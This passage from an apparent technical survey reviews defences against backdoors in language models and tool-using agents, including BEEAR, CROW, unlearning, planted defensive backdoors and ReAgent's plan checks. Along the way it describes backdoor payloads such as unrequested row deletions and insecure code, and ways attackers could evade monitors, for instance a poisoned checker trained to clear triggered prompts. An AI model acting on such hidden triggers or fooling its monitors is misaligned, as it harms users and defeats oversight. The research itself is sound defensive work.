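| Two poisoned through human feedback | Comply with harmful requests | 95.0% and 99.2% | 2.5% and 0.8% |
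| One based on the Sleeper Agents data | Write insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR, which searches hidden states, with a search for trigger tokens at the end of the request. When the real trigger was also at the end and the token search used the right length, the two methods did about equally well. When the real trigger was at the beginning, the token search took more than 20 hours and left an attack success rate of 79%, compared with 8% for BEEAR. Searching hidden states therefore removes the need to guess where the trigger is.

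The defender still has to guess what the payload is. For the insecure-code model, BEEAR used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's dataset, though not the same ones the attacker used, which is a generous assumption about what a defender would have. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may not work if the attacker wants something unrelated to the defender's examples, such as inserting a particular web address. The test also had only 17 tasks, so even with no failures, the real failure rate could be as high as about 16%.

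Helpfulness scores rose slightly after the repair in all eight models, but the poisoned models' scores were low to begin with. One scored 3.6 out of 10 before the repair and 4.2 after it, while the original model scored 6.4. All of these results come from BEEAR's own developers, who did not test it against an attacker who knew about the method. The developers suggest that such an attacker might train the model so that different triggered requests shift in different directions and no single δ represents them all.

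### CROW

CROW fine-tunes the model on clean text, with a penalty for abrupt changes in hidden states between layers, and needs no examples of bad behaviour. Min and colleagues based it on their observation that hidden states normally change smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger in a poisoned model causes abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. The team's later runtime monitor, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, looks for a similar signal without changing the weights.

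For a text of T tokens in a model with N layers, let h(t, l) be the hidden state of token t at layer l. The penalty is

C = average over t and l of [1 − cos(h(t, l), h(t, l−1))].

The cosine is 1 when two successive states point in the same direction, so C is zero when the direction never changes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a clean example through the model and calculate C.
2. Change every number in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises C.
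3. Run the altered input through the model and calculate the new penalty, C′.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary training loss on the clean example plus α × C′.

The altered input stands in for the unknown trigger. The aim is to keep a small disturbance at the input small as it passes through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would grow by about 37%.

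Min and colleagues support this with a bound on how much each layer can enlarge a disturbance, but their penalty doesn't guarantee that bound. A layer can change its input very little on the training examples and still react strongly to an input that wasn't among them. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether smoothness on clean text carries over to real triggers.

CROW needs 100 clean examples, and it took less than four minutes on one A100 GPU for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five attacks.

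| Model and payload | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, slanted answers | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, slanted answers | 57.2% | 30.3% | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, slanted answers | 53.3% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 66.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 1.7% |

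(The paper prints 92.1% for the undefended refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B, but its five individual results average 84.1%.)

Two refusal backdoors still had success rates of 19.6% and 25.0% after CROW, higher than the averages suggest. Raising α by 1 brought the 19.6% rate below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell that α was too low. The defender also can't simply choose a high value, because in a test on CodeLlama-7B, doubling α from 5.5 to 11 reduced the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

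On Llama-2-7B models poisoned to give slanted answers, CROW raised average helpfulness from 2.5 to 3.8, but plain fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples raised it to 5.3. CROW's smoothness penalty prevented some of the possible improvement in ordinary abilities.

Other teams got much weaker results with CROW. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 65.2% to 44.6%. Their backdoors had a different payload, and they ran CROW with its default settings, whereas its developers adjusted α for different tasks. Both differences could have contributed, but the result is still some evidence of a weakness in CROW, because a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't choose the payload or tune α to it.

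Das and colleagues tried CROW on their biased Llama-2-7B models. It brought most of them closer to the original model's tone, but models that gave negative answers about a whole topic often stayed clearly negative. Some models trained to be more positive became more negative than the original. CROW also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while CleanGen didn't.

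An attacker who expects CROW could try to train a backdoor that causes no abrupt changes. Min and colleagues say they haven't tested this. It may be possible for some triggers, since similar training let one backdoor evade their runtime monitor on most triggered requests.

### Suppression and erasure

A low attack success rate after a repair shows that the trigger no longer produces the payload, but the model may still retain what it learned. Fu and Gao distinguish this suppression of the backdoor from its erasure, and they tested the difference on LoRA adapters.

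Their starting point is a repair called subspace projection, which needs no training. An adapter adds BA to a weight matrix, and everything it adds passes through B at the end. The defender takes 12 ordinary instructions and appends six different suffixes to each. For each of the 72 pairs, the defender measures how the suffix changes the adapter's output:

d = BA(z_with − z_without),

where the two z's are the average inputs to the matrix with and without the suffix. Singular value decomposition then gives the direction u along which these 72 differences vary most. The repair replaces B with

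B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B,

which removes everything the adapter writes in that direction. If u pointed along the first number in the output, for example, the adapter would no longer be able to affect that number. The defender repeats this for every matrix that the adapter changes, which takes less than five seconds for a model with half a billion parameters.

By the usual measure, this works well. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the payload appeared on 70.3% of 1,000 test inputs before the repair and on none after it. The repair also reduced the attack's measured success rate to zero on five of the other six model configurations. It worked even when the defender knew nothing about the trigger and used polite suffixes such as "thank you".

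That last result is less encouraging than it seems. Polite suffixes work because a few strong directions dominate an adapter's output, so almost any change to the input shows up along the strongest one. The repair therefore removes the adapter's main direction, whether that direction carries a backdoor or something useful. Fu and Gao showed this with a clean adapter that taught a model to give short replies. The replies averaged 56 characters before the repair and 119 after, compared with 141 for the model without the adapter.

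To see whether any of the backdoor remained, they merged each repaired adapter into its base model and briefly trained the result on five poisoned examples. A clean model can also learn a backdoor from those examples, so the repaired model should be judged by how much faster it learns the backdoor than a clean model does. The table gives attack success rates on 12 new prompts after one and two passes over the five examples. It includes a two-sided projection by Li and Kim, which also removes directions from the adapter's input.

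| Starting point | Before training | One pass | Two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Projection of one direction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Li and Kim's two-sided projection | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Two-sided projection of six directions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
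| Adapter trained only on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

After the one-direction repair, a single pass fully restored the backdoor, while the clean model still showed no sign of it at that point. The low loss also shows that the repaired model already assigned the payload a fairly high probability. The backdoor returned just as quickly in fine-pruned adapters. All of these repairs suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

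The result depended on how much of the adapter's response to the trigger was left. Removing one direction on each side left 58% of that response, by size. As Fu and Gao removed more directions one at a time, the success rate after one pass fell from 100% to 42% when 23% of the response was left, and to zero when 12% was left. At that point the model learned the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model did. But removing six directions also removed about two thirds of B, and with it much of what else the adapter had learned.

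The backdoor returned after two training passes however much was removed, because the clean model also learns it in two passes. It took longer to return only in adapters that contained directions from clean training, and it had returned in those by the third pass.

The practical danger of the leftover backdoor depends on who trains the model next. An attacker who can add five poisoned examples to later training could poison a clean model almost as easily, so the leftover backdoor saves that attacker only one training pass. The backdoor would matter much more if harmless fine-tuning could also revive it, but Fu and Gao's test used poisoned examples, so it doesn't show whether it can.

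Suppression itself failed in some cases. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the trained trigger still worked every time after the one-direction repair. The backdoor was spread across all eight channels of the adapter, and the success rate reached zero only when Fu and Gao shrank the whole of B by 70%. A trigger based on a sentence pattern, the double negative, still worked 54% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, though removing six directions stopped it. Repairing only the early layers raised the success rate from 60.4% to 70.8%, and repairing only the middle layers raised it to 66.7%.

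The main results for BEEAR, CROW and Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning are all attack success rates measured right after the repair. They are evidence that the repair suppresses the backdoor, but claiming that it removes the backdoor would also require testing how quickly each repaired model relearns it.

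## Unlearning a backdoor whose trigger is recovered, or planting one that is known

A defender who has recovered a backdoor's trigger can unlearn the backdoor by training the model directly on triggered inputs, then use the trigger to test the repair. A defender who can't recover the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and unlearn that one, which sometimes removes the attacker's backdoor too.

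### Unlearning data and unlearning a behaviour

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. Data unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance because the person they describe has asked for their deletion. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the part to forget, the unlearning procedure U should give

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F).

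The result should be about the same as a model trained without F. Retraining from scratch achieves this exactly, but it takes too much compute for a large model, so most methods approximate it by adjusting the trained weights.

Unlearning a behaviour has a looser goal than unlearning data. The payload should stop appearing on triggered inputs, and the model should otherwise work as before. If the repaired database assistant no longer deletes rows but now adds a needless apology to every reply about an update, it has unlearned the behaviour but not the poisoned data, because a model trained without that data wouldn't apologise.

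Data unlearning also needs a nearly complete list of the poisoned examples, because the backdoor can keep working if the defender misses even a few hundred. Unlearning the behaviour doesn't require this list, but the defender must have the trigger or some triggered inputs.

Approximate unlearning methods may fail even when given a complete list of the poisoned examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned image classifiers and language models in different ways, then gave several of these methods the poisoned examples to forget. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that they offered little advantage over retraining. Later work on backdoors has concentrated on the model's behaviour and found another fault in one standard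 unlearning method.

### Two training objectives

Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on answer y to input x, which is −log P(y | x). Let x ⊕ t be an input with the trigger added, a the payload and y the correct answer. The first objective raises the loss on the payload while holding down the loss on clean data:

L₁ = average of ℓ(x, y) − λ × average of ℓ(x ⊕ t, a).

The second trains triggered inputs towards their correct answers:

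L₂ = average of ℓ(x, y) + λ × average of ℓ(x ⊕ t, y).

Training minimizes L₁ or L₂, and λ sets the weight of the triggered inputs. The first method is called gradient ascent because the minus sign makes training increase the payload's loss. That loss has no upper limit, since −log P keeps growing as P approaches zero. Unless training is limited, the second term can outweigh the first and ruin the model's ordinary abilities.

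L₁ also doesn't specify what the model should do instead of producing the payload. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can move a backdoor to another label instead of removing it. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores to probabilities. One step of gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the score of every other label k in proportion to its current probability pₖ.

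In an invented example, a classifier sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Science. It gives a business story with the trigger probabilities of 0.90 for Sports (the attacker's label), 0.08 for World and 0.01 for each of the other two. Gradient ascent then raises the score for World eight times as fast as the score for Business, so the classifier may end up labelling triggered stories World. The attack success rate counts only Sports, so it would fall to zero even though the trigger still decides the label. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. Something similar could happen in a language model, where making one deletion query improbable doesn't stop the model from writing a different one.

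L₂ avoids the problem by specifying the answer the model should give. The training examples are easy to make because the defender only has to add the trigger to a clean example and keep the original answer. For the database assistant, the examples pair requests containing "update" with queries that change the address and do nothing else.

### Why the trigger has to be accurate

Both objectives train only on the trigger the defender supplies. If the real trigger is different, the backdoor can survive even though the repair looks perfect in the defender's tests.

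A toy model with two numbers per input shows how. Let the probability of the payload be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w · z − 5,

where z is the pattern that the trigger creates inside the model and w is what poisoning has taught the model to look for. Say that w = (10, 0) and the real trigger creates the pattern (1, 0). Then s = 5 and the payload appears 99.3% of the time. A search finds another string, with the pattern (0.6, 0.8). Its score is 6 − 5 = 1, so it produces the payload 73% of the time, and the defender accepts it as the trigger.

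Training on the recovered string can only move w along that string's own pattern. The defender continues until w · z is zero for the recovered string, which happens at

w = (10, 0) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, −4.8).

The real trigger now has a score of 6.4 − 5 = 1.4.

| | Payload before unlearning | Payload after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered string | 73% | 0.7% |
| Real trigger | 99.3% | 80% |

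The repair's effect on the real trigger depends on how much the two patterns overlap, measured by the cosine between them. The cosine here is 0.6. If it were 0.9, the same procedure would reduce the real trigger's success to about 4%. In a real model, training on one string also changes other layers, so the repair may carry over more or less than this.

### Using a detector to choose what to unlearn

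A defender can avoid reconstructing the trigger by collecting real inputs that contain it. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a user who has downloaded a poisoned text classifier and has a few clean examples, but not the training data. A detector screens incoming texts, and the user then makes the model unlearn its behaviour on the ones the detector flags.

The detector makes two measurements. First, it measures how far the new text's representation lies from the clean average in the three layers that best separate the classifier's labels on clean data. Second, it uses singular value decomposition to check whether the changes in the representation from each layer to the next lie mostly along one direction, which Hu and colleagues take as a likely sign of a trigger. The detector puts both measurements on a common scale and combines them, with a threshold set to flag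 5% of clean texts.

For the unlearning step, the defender keeps the poisoned model as a fixed "teacher" and trains a LoRA adapter on a copy of it, the "student". The loss is

L = −λ₁ × KL(student, teacher) + λ₂ × ℓ(x, y),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term applies to flagged texts and pushes the student's answers away from the teacher's. The second applies to clean texts and keeps their answers correct. This is a relative of gradient ascent, because it penalises the old answer without specifying a new one.

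Hu and colleagues tested DUP on film reviews, with four models and four attacks. The attack success rate was between 0% and 5.8% after DUP, compared with 23% to 99.9% after ONION, which deletes odd words from the input. On BERT, a small language model, dropping the clean-data term removed the backdoor but also destroyed the model's accuracy, whereas dropping the unlearning term left the backdoor mostly intact.

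Unlearning can work even when the detector misses many triggered texts. On BERT, the detector missed 44% of the reviews with a grammatical trigger, which would make it a poor defence by itself, but unlearning on the texts it flagged still reduced that attack's success rate to 5.5%.

Training the model to represent poisoned inputs like clean ones helped the attacker only a little. On BERT, it raised the attack's success rate after the repair from 5.8% to 12.3% for a trigger based on writing style, and by at most three percentage points for the other three triggers.

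All the tests used classifiers with at most 3 billion parameters, and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. DUP also cannot unlearn anything until it has triggered inputs, and until then the detector is the only protection.

### Making the trigger irrelevant

Chapagain and colleagues' method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning, is closer to the second objective. It trains the model to respond the same way to a text with and without the trigger, so a shift to any other label counts as an error.

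The defender first clusters the training data to find suspicious examples. Words or phrases that are unusually common in those examples become the estimated trigger, or a grammatical pattern if the examples share one. The defender then inserts the estimated trigger into clean texts and trains on the resulting pairs with the loss

L = ℓ(x, y) + L_pred + 0.1 × L_rep + 0.05 × L_reg.

L_pred is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the two texts in a pair, summed over both directions. L_rep is one minus the cosine similarity between their internal representations. L_reg is the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, and it limits how much the repair can change the model.

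Chapagain and colleagues also use a stricter test than the attack success rate. They compare the repaired model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch without the poison. This returns to the data unlearning standard of matching a retrained model, at least for triggered inputs.

One of their results shows why the stricter test matters. They repaired Llama-2-7B film-review classifiers that had a grammatical trigger. Rival methods included Negative Preference Optimization, which treats the payload as an answer to avoid.

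| | Triggered reviews moved to the attacker's label | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Preference Optimization | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning | 20.0% | 79.4% |
| Retrained without poison | not given | 79.0% |

Negative Preference Optimization is clearly better by attack success rate. But about half of the reviews belong under each label, so its accuracy of 66.9% means that it mislabelled roughly 60% of the triggered reviews that did belong under the attacker's label. The trigger had begun to push reviews towards the opposite label. Negative Preference Optimization's accuracy also varied between its three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The new method's 20% is less alarming because even the retrained model got 21% of the triggered reviews wrong. The grammatical rewriting seems to make them harder to classify.

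The same reversal could have happened in DUP's tests on film reviews, where the published figures are accuracy on clean reviews and attack success rate.

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning beat the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, judged mainly by comparison with retraining. It failed on a Mistral-7B model that classified news, where a grammatical trigger still worked 69% of the time after unlearning, and the best competing method did no better.

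Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the defender estimates the trigger. They didn't measure the quality of their estimates or repeat the tests with the true triggers, so nobody can tell whether a failure such as the one on Mistral came from a bad estimate or from the unlearning itself. All 45 combinations used classification tasks, where the defender can compare a few label probabilities, which is easier than comparing two free-form answers.

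### Training a model to state its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind the payload-searching scanner BAIT, tries to get the trigger of a text-generating model from the model itself. The paper calls the result backdoor self-awareness, which it defines as a model's ability to name its trigger when the trigger isn't in the prompt.

Poisoned models can't normally state their own trigger. Training teaches a model that the trigger leads to the payload, but models are bad at using such a link in reverse, a weakness known as the reversal curse. One proposed remedy is to add a copy of each training example with the question and answer swapped. Shen and colleagues found that this reversal training alone barely helped on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and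 even the best of 200 guesses averaged below 0.05.

They therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good guesses:

1. Show the model a request that it should refuse or handle safely, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to reason about what its trigger might be and propose one.
2. Add the proposed trigger to ten such requests and give them to a frozen copy of the model.
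3. Have another language model judge how often the frozen copy misbehaves.
4. Reward the guess, and update the model to make guesses with higher rewards more likely.

If E is the share of the ten requests on which the guess works, and S is a score for shortness between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = (E + E × S) / 2.

A five-token guess has S = 0.9. If it works on eight of the ten requests, E = 0.8 and the reward is (0.8 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.76. A short guess that never works has a reward of 0, because S is always multiplied by E.

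At first almost every guess fails, so the model has little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore store promising guesses and reuse them in later training steps. In one run without this store, the model generated the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it. With the store, the guesses for four of the five test models went from useless to effective within a short stretch of training. This took about 20 steps for a model whose trigger was the word "SUDO".

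The fifth model, which wrote insecure code, improved more gradually. It kept producing ordinary phrases, other than the planted trigger, that also led to insecure code. After training, the overlap between stated and real triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1 across the five models. The lowest score came from a model that gave five repetitions of a character when the real trigger had ten, though five were still enough to produce the payload.

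To unlearn the backdoor, Shen and colleagues added the five best guesses at the trigger to requests, paired those requests with safe answers, and trained the model on the pairs. They did the same with triggers found by gradient search, which swaps tokens one at a time to make the payload more likely. The table shows how often the real trigger still worked. It includes BEEAR, which searches the hidden states for the trigger's effect.

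| What the backdoor does | No defence | BEEAR | Triggers from gradient search | Triggers the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 18.2% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Ignores the limits set by its operator | 85.4% | 0.5% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Complies with harmful requests, learned from harmless-looking examples | 67.3% | 42.0% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
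| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 36.4% | 0% |

The training procedure was the same in the last two columns, so the difference comes from the triggers. This fits the toy example, in which a string that only partly overlaps with the real trigger leaves most of the backdoor intact. But a recovered string doesn't always have to resemble the trigger. The strings that guided Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning were mostly gibberish.

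BEEAR did better than unlearning with the stated triggers on two of the five backdoors, but it had large side effects. On the model that ignored its operator's limits, it cut the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 69.6 to 10.8. On the gibberish model, it cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, from 39.7% to 11.9%. Unlearning with the stated triggers changed MMLU-Pro scores by about one point at most, but lowered XSTest scores by up to 16 points.

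Stated triggers can also be used to filter prompts. Shen and colleagues left the poisoned model unchanged and had another model check each prompt for the stated triggers or anything similar in meaning. This distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 89% to 100% accuracy.

The reinforcement learning failed without reversal training first, and reversal training uses the poisoned data. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but not someone who has downloaded a model. Such a company also has the clean base model. Once it knows a trigger such as "SUDO", it could delete every training example that contains the word and fine-tune the base model again, which is exact data unlearning with modest compute. For this company, recovering the trigger is more useful than the unlearning that follows.

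The defender must also know what kind of payload to look for, because in step 3 a judge has to recognise misbehaviour. For the database assistant, the judge would have to notice an unrequested deletion in a query that also changes the address correctly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that training takes far more resources than it does for older defences.

### Planting a known backdoor

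*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the case where the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Its method, Locphylax, adds two more backdoors to the suspect model. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data for the task.

1. Choose two triggers, such as "Make life better" and a nonsense word, and train the model to answer "What can I say" whenever it sees either one. Keep training on clean examples at the same time.
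2. During this training, add a penalty that pulls the two triggers' representations together in the last layer.
3. Train the model again on inputs that contain the two planted triggers, this time with correct answers, along with more clean examples.

The penalty in step 2 is

C = sum over both triggers of [average ‖h − μ_own‖² + average ‖h − μ_other‖²],

where h is the last layer's hidden state for an input with one of the planted triggers, μ_own is the average for that trigger and μ_other is the average for the other one. C is small when all these inputs end up in the same place.

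The method works because the defender's backdoor tends to overwrite the attacker's. Lin and colleagues found that after the first two steps, the attacker's trigger often produced the defender's chosen response, "What can I say", instead of the original payload. Step 3 replaces that response with correct answers, and the correction carries over to the attacker's trigger even though the defender has never seen it.

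Lin and colleagues illustrate this gathering with two-dimensional maps of the hidden states. Such maps can distort distances, so their experiment on attention heads is better evidence. They disabled the selective attention of one head at a time in a poisoned Qwen model. Before the planting, the heads that mattered most for the attacker's trigger were in layer 18. Afterwards, they were in layer 4, the planted triggers depended on them too, and disabling a single one reduced the attacker's success by 94% on average. This suggests that the old and new backdoors had come to share the same mechanism.

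The main test used three models that classified film reviews, each poisoned with a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. The average attack success rate after the repair was 4.41%. The averages for the other methods below come from the paper's results for each model.

| Defence | How it works | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Continues training on clean examples | 73.8% |
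| Neural Attention Distillation | Fine-tunes a copy on clean data, then trains the model to match the copy's attention | 68.2% |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor that suppresses the attacker's | 32.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | Mixes in weights from the clean pre-trained model, then fine-tunes | 18.5% |
| Locphylax | Plants two backdoors, then corrects their answers | 4.41% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 94% to 95%. The abstract claims an advantage of at least 28.1% over existing methods, but Fine-Mixing is only about 14 points behind. However, Fine-Mixing needs a clean copy of the pre-trained model, and Locphylax doesn't.

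The payload in this test was the word "Aha" before an otherwise normal answer. This is a mild test, because a fixed word at the start of a reply is probably easy to overwrite with another fixed phrase. Lin and colleagues also tried harder cases. After repair with Locphylax, backdoors planted by editing the weights or through human feedback succeeded at most 8.25% of the time, including those that made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack in which the poisoned model first pretended to refuse and then complied never succeeded after the repair, but with only 26 samples the real rate could be as high as about 11%.

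A grammatical trigger was more resistant and still worked 23% of the time. The defender's triggers were an odd phrase and a nonsense word, which are much more like the triggers in the main test than like a grammatical pattern. This gives reason to doubt that the method covers every kind of trigger. A common word such as "update" might be harder still, because Locphylax relies on triggered inputs being distinct from normal ones inside the model. Lin and colleagues' tests didn't involve tools. A later section covers the results of planting backdoors in tool-calling agents.

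### When removing one backdoor removes another

Locphylax deliberately pulls backdoors together before removing them. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing one backdoor can weaken others without that step. They gave models eight backdoors, each with a different sequence of three unusual words as its trigger. The payloads came in pairs:

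- continue the text in French, or in German
- describe something positive, or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write only in capitals, or only in lower case

To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then tested the other seven backdoors. A control model received the same training without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working, so ordinary forgetting didn't explain any weakening of backdoors in the other models.

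On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. But in every model, removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence payloads, "BOB" and "ALICE", working almost every time, although removing one of those two weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model.

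The test closest to a real defence used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in pretraining. Bouger and colleagues planted the other six backdoors after pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the planted lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German ones. A defender might therefore be able to weaken a pretraining backdoor by planting and removing a new one, if the two happen to be related.

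To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compare the changes that each one makes inside the model. They take prompts containing the trigger of backdoor b. For each attention head and each of the model's other processing blocks, they measure how much the activity changes when they remove b, and how much it changes when they remove another backdoor, b′. The Cross Activation Shift Distance adds up the differences:

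CASD(b′, b) = Σ over components of |change from removing b′ − change from removing b|.

In an invented example with three components, removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so its distance from the French removal is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Removing "BOB" changes them by 0, 0 and 0.4, which gives a distance of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the German removal is the closer match.

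Smaller distances went with lower remaining attack success rates. The average rank correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match in order, was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the four Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model. The relation looked more like a threshold than a gradual change. The French backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B kept working until the distance had fallen far enough, then failed abruptly.

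Some of this correlation is expected whatever the cause. Once a trigger stops working, the model processes triggered prompts much like ordinary text, so its activity will tend to resemble the activity after a direct removal. A defender also can't use the measure to predict whether a planted backdoor will help, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger and a successful removal to compare with.

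Bouger and colleagues warn that all their triggers had the same form. Training a model to ignore one sequence of three odd words may partly teach it to ignore such sequences in general, so a trigger with a different length or form might not be affected. The payloads that survived are fixed sentences, the kind BAIT is most likely to find, so a defender could scan for those first and then plant backdoors to target the kinds of payload that BAIT can't recover.

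## Checking an agent's plans and tool calls while it works

Whether a deletion is malicious depends on what the user asked for. If a user tells the database assistant to remove customer 412, a query that deletes the customer's row is correct. If the user asks only for a change of address, the same query is malicious. A weight scan has no user request to examine, and a request filter runs before the query exists, so neither can compare the two. An agent-level defence runs alongside the agent and can check whether the request, the query, the agent's written thoughts and the result of each tool call are consistent. It can do this without the weights or any knowledge of the trigger.

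*BackdoorAgent* (2026) gives another reason to look at the whole task. Planning, memory and tool results all shape an agent's output, and they may dilute the statistical traces that model-level defences look for. Dedicated backdoor defences for agents "remain comparatively scarce", according to *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of agent security by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues. The only one the survey describes is ReAgent, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025 and tested on their poisoned database assistants, among other agents.

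### Comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

ReAgent makes two comparisons. At each step i, it compares the agent's thought Tᵢ with its action Aᵢ:

κ_exec(Tᵢ, Aᵢ) = 1 if the action is consistent with the thought, and 0 otherwise.

When the agent has finished, a language model M reads all n thoughts and guesses what the user asked for. With p as the prompt for this job, the reconstructed instruction is

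I′ = M(T₁, …, Tₙ | p).

ReAgent then compares it with the user's real instruction, I:

κ_plan(I, I′) = 1 if the two instructions are consistent, and 0 otherwise.

A zero from either function raises an alarm.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to set the salary of full-time sales staff to 50,000. The agent's thought describes only that update, but its action then also deletes those employees. Because the action doesn't match the thought, κ_exec is 0, and ReAgent flags the deletion as the suspicious part.

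An attacker could avoid this by training the agent to mention the deletion in its thought as well, but the reconstructed instruction would then be to update the salaries and delete the employees. That isn't what the user asked for, so κ_plan would be 0. An attack passes both checks only if the agent's actions match its thoughts and its thoughts match the request. If both checks were perfect, only a payload that fits the request would get through.

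Real checks are easier for an attacker to evade. A thought such as "I will now run the queries this task needs" is vague enough to be consistent with a deletion, and an instruction reconstructed from it wouldn't include the deletion. Li and colleagues didn't test vague thoughts.

The two checks also run at different times. The software can hold each action until the first check finishes, which would stop the deletion. The second check runs after the task is over, when the rows are already gone, but it can still alert the user to restore a backup and stop using the agent.

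In ReAgent, the agent's own model does the reconstruction and makes both comparisons. Li and colleagues also tried standard textual similarity scores for the second comparison, but these separated attacks from harmless tasks poorly. The real and reconstructed instructions may differ by only a word, such as a brand name, so their similarity is high whether or not there is an attack. In one test, asking the model to explain its verdict lowered the false positive rate from 38% to 6% and the attack success rate from 14% to 10%.

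Using a poisoned model to check itself is risky because the checking prompt contains the user's instruction, and therefore the trigger. An attacker who controls training could teach the model to report nothing suspicious whenever a checking prompt contains the trigger. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack. They assume that the model can still analyse text properly, because users wouldn't choose an agent that couldn't. A defender could avoid the attack by giving the checks to a separate, trusted model, but this means running a second model.

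The published prompts also differ from the formal definition, in which the instruction is reconstructed from the thoughts alone. The prompt for database tasks has the model use both the thoughts and the database commands. In the salary example, the reconstructed instruction includes the deletion even though neither of the agent's thoughts mentions it. With the commands available, the second check can also catch backdoors that leave the thoughts clean. That may be why it did about as well as the first check on such backdoors with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

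### ReAgent's results

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of agent:

- A file-management agent deletes text files when the request contains ".txt".
- The database assistant deletes rows when the request contains "update".
- A shopping agent buys Adidas shoes when the request contains "sneaker".

Each backdoor came in two versions. The payload appeared only in the agent's action in the action-only version, and in both its thought and its action in the thought-action version. The attacks follow earlier work, including *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, a 2024 paper that set out a general framework for agent backdoors.

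The agents used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and half of their training data was poisoned. Li and colleagues justify this high rate by noting that an attacker who runs the training can poison as much of the data as they like. That assumption reasonably describes a malicious publisher, but not someone who slips a few hundred examples into a large dataset.

They compared ReAgent with rephrasing, pruning and SelfCheckGPT. For rephrasing, the agent reworded the user's request before acting on it. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the intuition that factual answers tend to stay the same across samples, while made-up ones tend to contradict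 each other.

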